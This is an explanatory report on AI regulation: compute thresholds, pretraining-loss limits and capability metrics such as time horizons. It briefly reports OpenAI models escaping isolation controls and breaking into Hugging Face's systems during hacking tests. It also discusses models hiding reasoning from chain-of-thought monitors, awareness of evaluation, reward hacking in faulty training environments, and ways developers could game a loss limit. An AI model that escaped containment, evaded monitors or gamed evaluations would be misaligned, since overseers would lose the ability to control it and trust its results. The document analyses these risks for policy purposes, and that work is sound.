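On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people outside the company generally overestimated how much compute it used. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations, in some cases considerably less, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, quotes the statement and adds that McCandlish confirmed the count included reinforcement learning and other later training, so a narrow definition of training does not explain the low figure.

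The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and concluded that compute was a less accurate guide to the frontier than people had assumed. He also concluded that as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, its abilities could grow faster even if training runs do not. He still considered compute an essential input to AI development, but thought regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

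McCandlish also gave an example of what a compute threshold of 10^26 can miss. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. McCandlish said regulation did not cover the incident because the rules relied on the compute threshold alone. If he is right, the threshold failed to do what California chose it to do, since SB 53 is largely a law for collecting reports of such incidents.

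OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A state review in November went further, recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and use (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

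The disclosure bears out Hooker's main warning and counts against the expectation that the link between compute and risk would weaken slowly enough for lawmakers to keep up. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and as recently as October 2025 a Carnegie Endowment summary (2025) described its threshold as designed to cover the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks.

But "most" allows exceptions, and McCandlish did not give a figure for each model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the forum thread, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov's figures are guesses, but if they are right, the threshold still covered the company's strongest models and missed the second tier. A threshold that covers each company's strongest model is useful but incomplete, because the models just below the top may be nearly as dangerous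 and far more widely used.

The thread also covers what the disclosure means for international agreements. Some proposals for slowing AI depend on monitoring every cluster of computers large enough to train a dangerous model. If smaller clusters are enough, a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the first dangerous model takes. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability took 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods then cut the requirement to a third. A copy would still take 10^26 operations, or 70 million hours on an H100, which is hard to conceal. Each further gain in efficiency would make hiding the project easier.

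### Can outsiders check the count?

Compute is easy to measure for anyone who can see the training records, but outsiders have had to guess because companies treat the figures as trade secrets. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures would put the company at some disadvantage to its competitors. Erben and colleagues found that, among companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods and how it divided its compute.

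The guesses can be far off. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, on about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved the number of chips and proposed several other changes to make the figures fit, including a smaller model and higher-precision arithmetic. Anyone who wants to know which models California's law covers has to rely largely on estimates like these.

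Heim and Koessler expected the companies that supply computing power to provide an independent check. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered computing providers. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they may have no outside supplier to provide this check. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which could also reveal undeclared training runs.

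Developers can also spread training over several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That run took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, so it does not show that developers could train a leading model across continents.

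A training run split across ten sites has the same legal status as one at a single site, because the laws count total operations wherever they take place, but it is harder to detect. An inspector who sees a tenth of the chips at one site, or a cloud company that supplies a tenth of the computing, cannot tell that the whole run is above the threshold.

### The dispute over a federal threshold at 10^25

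When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish's figures show that the higher threshold exempts most of Anthropic's recent models, which explains the change. He thinks the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, which would put more of its models between the two thresholds. He does not know the competitors' figures.

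In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that used a training-compute threshold of 10^25. Safety advocates were among the first to object, angry that the government could block a model only if it threatened very serious harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the test as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill. These critics objected to how the bill would treat models above the threshold, not to the threshold itself.

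David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, criticized the proposed compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which he conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

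If complying cost a hypothetical $2 million per model, it would add 14% to the cost of a $14 million training run and 0.14% to that of a $1.4 billion one. If the price of computing fell by a third each year, a run of 10^25 operations would cost less than $2 million after five years, and many more companies could afford one. Heim and Koessler mention falling costs as a reason to raise a threshold over time, and better algorithms as a reason to lower it, which is Anthropic's position.

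Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker after McCandlish's statement four days later. Some leading models may use that much training compute, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of it, so a threshold near 10^27 would exempt them.

Compute thresholds do protect small companies, as their defenders say. A rule with no threshold would apply to every student who trains a model, and few people can spend $14 million on a single run. But at 10^25, compute alone no longer separates small companies from large ones very well. California uses a revenue test to do so. If a federal law kept a revenue test, as Anthropic's reference to large developers suggests, a start-up could train above 10^25 and stay exempt from most duties until its revenue reached the limit. Sacks's objection would still partly apply, because a growing company would reach that limit long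 before it was as rich as Anthropic or OpenAI.

A threshold of 10^25 would also cover more models every year. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025, and Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that the total would reach 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a few dozen specialists could not examine that many closely, and by then most would be far behind the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would cover a much steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year.

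A relative threshold would still have missed DeepSeek's R1, whose training compute was less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run to calculate a tenth of it, so the law would have to require the leading companies to report figures that most of them keep secret.

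## Could pretraining loss serve as a limit on AI development?

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. *Pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, avoids that problem because better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on this number. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and argued that such a limit would miss much of what makes models capable.

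### From probabilities to a single score

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score a model, a tester takes a text that it did not train on and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and checks how likely it considered "chocolate". The *cross-entropy loss* averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* tokens, and *perplexity* puts the same result on another scale:

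loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.21 and the perplexity is 3.3. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 3.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

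The loss also measures how far the model could compress the text, because a model that predicts well needs little extra information to reconstruct it. Dividing the loss by ln 2 gives the average number of bits needed to store each token, which is 1.74 in this example.

Pretraining loss depends on both how confident a model is and how often it is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that selecting by perplexity does not always pick the more accurate model. Suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens ten times. The first is right eight times and always gives its choice a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.59. The second is right nine times with a probability of 0.99, but in its one mistake it gives the correct token a probability of only 0.001. Its average loss is 0.70, which is worse than the first model's even though it is right more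 often.

### Why tokenizers matter

A model's loss per token depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and companies use different tokenizers. Suppose two models can each compress the same 1,000 characters of English text to 600 bits. One model's tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 400. The first model has a loss of 1.66 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the second has a loss of 1.04 because the same total is divided among more tokens. A rule against any loss below 1.2 nats per token would forbid the second model and allow the first, though they predict the text equally well.

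The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the length of the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) ÷ (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.6.

The difference matters because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that a limit that did not adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who defended OpenAI's proposal, replied that nobody had suggested a specific rule yet and that the adjustment was not hard. Manheim accepted that the proposal allowed for such an adjustment, but thought that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

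Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of text. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) lists the text sample, along with the tokenizer and vocabulary, among the things that change the score. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase, which no other company can use, and Anthropic measured its models on different data, so nobody can tell from their figures which company's models predict text better.

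### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limit

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of text. If so, a measure of compression should track general ability better than a test of any one skill does. He published the loss of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The table gives some of his figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last two columns are calculated from the loss.

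| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits to store 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1,430 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 1,310 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.1 | 1,100 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 1,060 |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 980–1,010 |

OpenAI's models began producing important new mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore has a reason to expect danger at some loss below the present figures, but no estimate of how much danger each reduction in loss would bring. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reaction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted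 which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pachocki also argues for a limit because he expects human oversight to weaken as pretraining loss falls. Developers now supervise models partly through the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which a second model can read for signs of misbehaviour. A better-pretrained model can do more of the work without writing it down. Pachocki expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them, too. He proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor models well enough, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

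Pretraining loss has some advantages as a limit. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, but loss can keep falling. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which would let them stop to examine a model before the stage in which it learns to act on its own. They normally track loss throughout a training run, so they could halt the run at the limit.

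Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not give a number, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

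Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary titled *People must remain in control of the future*. This describes the current essay fairly, since a company cannot break a limit that has no number. It is less fair as a prediction, because companies would need to agree on a measure before they could negotiate a figure. The measure also fits poorly with Altman and Brockman's goal of limiting ability relative to people, because a loss of 0.70 on a company's private code does not indicate how a model compares with a person.

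### How quickly is the loss falling?

There may be little time left to choose a limit. Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and nearly two and a half years to reach 0.68.

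The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, which usually means fewer, longer tokens and a higher loss per token. An uncorrected curve would therefore understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer would not explain the curve's sudden fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

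Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the acceleration is real. Its loss fell by 0.034 between March 2023 and February 2025, and by 0.054 in the next 21 months, counting its latest unreleased model. The later rate is less than twice the earlier one, so the decline sped up much less than OpenAI's did. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different units and different data.

### What the loss misses

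In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Loss falls from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The most capable model Anthropic uses internally, an unreleased one from November, has a loss of 0.225. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and a much better guide to ability than training compute, but he sees three problems with basing a limit on it.

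The first is that pretraining loss cannot reflect anything a model learns afterwards. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
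| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason through problems. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, also had almost the same loss, about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

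Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be just as capable after enough further training. A limit on AI development needs the upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that no permitted model is too powerful.

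However, the strongest of these examples come from an unusual period. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI worked out how to train models to reason at length, a change it can make only once. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's curve as showing that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. On that reading, a limit on loss would have restrained an important source of progress in 2026.

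### Ivanov's estimate of what a cap would do

Vladimir Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models whose developers had published both the finished model and the pretrained model underneath it. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. (Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine.)

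Ivanov tested each pretrained model on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected the results for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a linear formula for the finished models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

index score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c* is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. It includes gains from better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and anything else that raised scores over time without lowering the loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52% of the total, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

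If that ratio held under a cap, progress would continue at about half speed. Developers would need nearly six years to gain the 40 points they would otherwise gain in three. At the ends of the interval, they would need four years or about eight and a half. Ivanov describes halving the speed of progress as the most that a cap could achieve, and adds that this might still be better than doing nothing, or even be the right amount of slowing.

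The estimate comes from a period without a cap, when companies could improve either stage of training. If a rule froze pretraining, they would move researchers and computers to post-training, which could then improve faster than it did in the sample. Post-training might instead run out of easy gains without better models to build on, in which case a cap would slow progress by more than half. Ivanov's data don't show which would happen. Ivanov is also unsure whether the trend applies to the leading closed models.

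The study is more reassuring about Ord's worry over code. Scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the main result was much the same whichever one Ivanov used. A measure based on code therefore seems to work reasonably well for open-weight models, but the study doesn't show that OpenAI's small private sample is equally reliable.

Kaplan's and Ivanov's results are more consistent than they first appear. Kaplan found that o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, a gain made in about a year. This is roughly three times the yearly gain Ivanov found on a similar scale, but Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it excludes the gain from inventing them. A cap on loss might cut progress roughly in half in ordinary years, but it would do little to limit the gain from another discovery of that size.

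### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could evade a limit on pretraining loss at almost no cost, since nobody buys a model for its loss. The company could make its model predict text badly on the test while still working well for customers. To get a low score on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to make the product worse or misreport the result.

The simplest way to evade a loss limit is to stop a model from outputting one letter. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. In a less extreme version, if one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of 10^−30, the average loss rises by about 0.07. That would raise a model's loss from 0.68, the bottom of Pachocki's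 range, to 0.75, where OpenAI's released models already are.

Other methods look like ordinary engineering. Developers usually lower the loss near the end of pretraining by shrinking the adjustments to a model's parameters, and they could change that schedule and recover the lost ability later. They could also train the model on a second objective besides prediction, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole noisy passage instead of predicting one token after another. Kaplan thinks companies might distort the loss in such ways without intending to cheat, because each would choose whatever the rule made convenient.

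The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal in which companies would not train any model to a lower loss for at least a few months. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) proposes that auditors read the training code and data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to check for hidden performance. If the loss dropped sharply after a small amount of ordinary training, the company had probably suppressed the model's performance.

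This would expose the missing Z, but it might not settle the harder cases. A company may have a good technical reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and this may raise their loss on single tokens as a side effect. Volkswagen's test-detecting software, by contrast, had no use other than cheating on emissions tests, so its purpose was hard to dispute once regulators understood how it worked.

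People disagree about how easily developers could manipulate loss. In the comments on Manheim's article, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could surely raise perplexity with only a trivial effect on the abilities they care about. Manheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that developers could easily sabotage a model's performance on a known set of texts. Larsen and colleagues likewise prefer a concrete number to a promise that each company will write a convincing safety case. Training compute, however, is harder to game than loss.

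### Where the work would go

Kaplan's third objection is that a ceiling on loss could make AI more dangerous. Companies would take a small, cheap pretrained model and apply far more reinforcement learning to it. They might even move some ordinary text prediction into the later stage, where the ceiling would not apply.

Kaplan believes that heavy reinforcement learning carries more risk, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, and a mistake in one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, says Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan also thinks a well-pretrained model generalises better from training meant to make it behave well.

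As evidence, Kaplan gives results from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training at around the same time. The average misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model became stronger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being evaluated, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison covers only four models, which differ mainly in their pretraining. It suggests that a stronger base model helps, but it does not test whether models would behave worse if they combined a small base with much more reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would encourage.

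Pachocki's worry about monitoring is a reason to limit pretraining, and Kaplan accepts much of the evidence for it. OpenAI has found that as models' loss falls, they can complete more tasks without a written chain of thought, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked to. Kaplan answers that developers can also use stronger pretrained models as monitors. He thinks a cap on pretraining with none on reinforcement learning would still be the greater risk.

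Whether pretraining loss should serve as a limit depends on which of two dangers is greater, and nobody has measured them on the same scale. If the main threat is unreadable reasoning, loss is fairly close to what a rule should control, even if it is a poor guide to overall ability. But if the main threat is badly designed rewards, limiting loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the more dangerous method. Companies could reduce this problem by limiting both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but they would then need a measure that covers the latter.

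### Progress that waits behind a limit

A limit on pretraining loss would restrict which models companies train, but their researchers could keep finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused improvements an *overhang*. A rival could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed or the company broke the agreement.

If companies stopped at a loss of 0.73 for a year while their methods kept improving at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, the first model after the pause could have a loss of about 0.57. Developers would then have passed Pachocki's entire range of 0.68 to 0.70 in one training run, without anyone having studied a model inside it. Research would probably slow during the pause, because developers could not try new methods on their largest models, but some of the jump would remain. Loosening the limit in small steps would also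 make the jump smaller.

Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that moved computers from capabilities research to safety research could move them back, and finished models would still exist if companies delayed their use. Larsen and colleagues suggest limiting research into pretraining methods as well as training runs, though such research is much harder to observe than a test result.

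They also think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for companies to create a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone. If they are right, a limit set at today's loss would come too late to prevent this. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party applied it, because it would allow more time and give companies a standard to improve. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use or make them wait before using new models. Manheim prefers to stop all training until companies have agreed on rules.

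According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself acknowledged several weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies, the weak connection to practical tests, gains made outside pretraining and the unknown minimum loss. Loss cannot fall to zero because some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same move would remove only about a sixth. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so equal reductions in loss may not mean equal gains in ability.

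### Tracking the loss without capping it

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements. Companies would track a capability index after all training had finished, test whether their models could evade monitoring, and estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research and how involved people still were. The last measurement addresses the danger that most concerns both companies, that AI systems might improve their successors without human oversight.

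Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan also connects the measurements to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which would give evaluators time to test it. Anthropic has separately delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

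Several people who doubt that loss could serve as a limit still want companies to publish it. Ajeya Cotra of METR was glad that OpenAI had done so and called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on in many possible schemes. Mowshowitz wrote on 30 November that every leading company should release its scores, even if outsiders could not at first compare them between companies. Anthropic released its figures four days later. Elvis Saravia, an AI researcher, welcomed the disclosure but warned that loss does not reflect the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning.

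The published curves have already given outsiders evidence that pretraining was improving quickly again and that both companies had unreleased models well ahead of their public ones. But 机器之心 reports that METR did not find a similar acceleration in capability scores, so a fall in loss is better treated as a reason to test a model than as a measure of how much more capable it has become.

A loss threshold that triggered oversight would use that information without requiring loss to be an upper bound on ability. If a company's new pretrained model fell below the threshold, the company might have to notify a regulator and test the model before starting reinforcement learning. It would have less reason to distort the score than under a ceiling. The rule would still miss models like o3, so it would need a second rule that applied after training.

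Any rule covering several companies would need a shared set of texts that none of them had trained on. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily. The set would have to stay secret or change often, since a model predicts texts it has seen in training too well. Ivanov's solution is to use only texts written after the models' training data ended. This would work for each new model, but comparing it with older models would require running those again on the new texts.

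## Can an AI model's capabilities or behaviour be measured well enough to set a limit?

Pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in post-training, so Kaplan and others would rather measure the finished model. They could combine its benchmark results into one score, find the longest tasks it can complete, test it for particular dangerous skills, estimate how much it speeds up AI research, or watch how it behaves. All of these measures relate more directly to harm than training compute does. But most have large errors, and these are often largest for the strongest models, which matter most for a limit.

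### One score from many benchmarks

Kaplan and Ivanov both compared models using versions of Epoch AI's capability index. A plain average of benchmark scores would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead borrows a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the exams together:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

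*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, the expected score rises to 73% for a model one unit stronger, 95% for a model three units stronger, and 98% for a model four units stronger.

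A single score makes sense because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which one underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. The remaining variation still matters for a limit, because a model could be average overall but unusually good at something dangerous.

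Critics object that such an index ranks models but doesn't measure the distances between them. In the example, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 95% to 98%, but only because of the curve Epoch chose. With a similar S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, the second gain would be about 30% smaller than the first, though the ranking would stay the same. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is one and a half times as capable as one that scores 100. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale.

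The objection weakens claims about speed more than it weakens a fixed threshold. A rule against models scoring above 160 works if the index correctly separates models above 160 from those below it. A rule limiting progress to ten points a year works only if ten points represent the same improvement at 120 as at 170. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four capability metrics and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which makes it less likely that the result came from the scale of a single metric, although metrics built from similar tests can share distortions.

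A fixed threshold also needs benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered. On the curve above, the step from 99% to 99.5% corresponds to 0.7 units, and a few wrong entries in the answer key could create or hide that difference. Epoch therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks, and a regulator would have to make sure that a score of 160 still meant the same level of capability afterwards. Developers can also train their models on problems that resemble the benchmarks.

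### Time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It does not describe how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

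1. METR pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

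The curve has the form

odds of success = (*H* ÷ *t*)^*k*

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how quickly success falls off. Suppose *H* is four hours and *k* is 1. The odds are then even at four hours, 4 to 1 at one hour and 99 to 1 at 2.4 minutes. The same model has a horizon of four hours at 50% reliability, one hour at 80% and 2.4 minutes at 99%. An employer who needs reliable work would look at the shortest of these. A hacker who can try ten times might care more about the horizon at 10% reliability, which is 36 hours.

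In 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have reached a horizon of about one working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. In a list of the method's limitations published by METR (2026), one of its creators put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3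 to 66 hours. A regulator enforcing a 20-hour limit could not have told whether Opus 4.6 was well below it or far above. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference equal to 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

The intervals widened because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks, but its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Someone has to time people doing the new tasks, and few professionals will spend several weeks on a test.

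The human times are themselves a source of error. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between people could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

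The same proportional increase in task length can also raise difficulty by different amounts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

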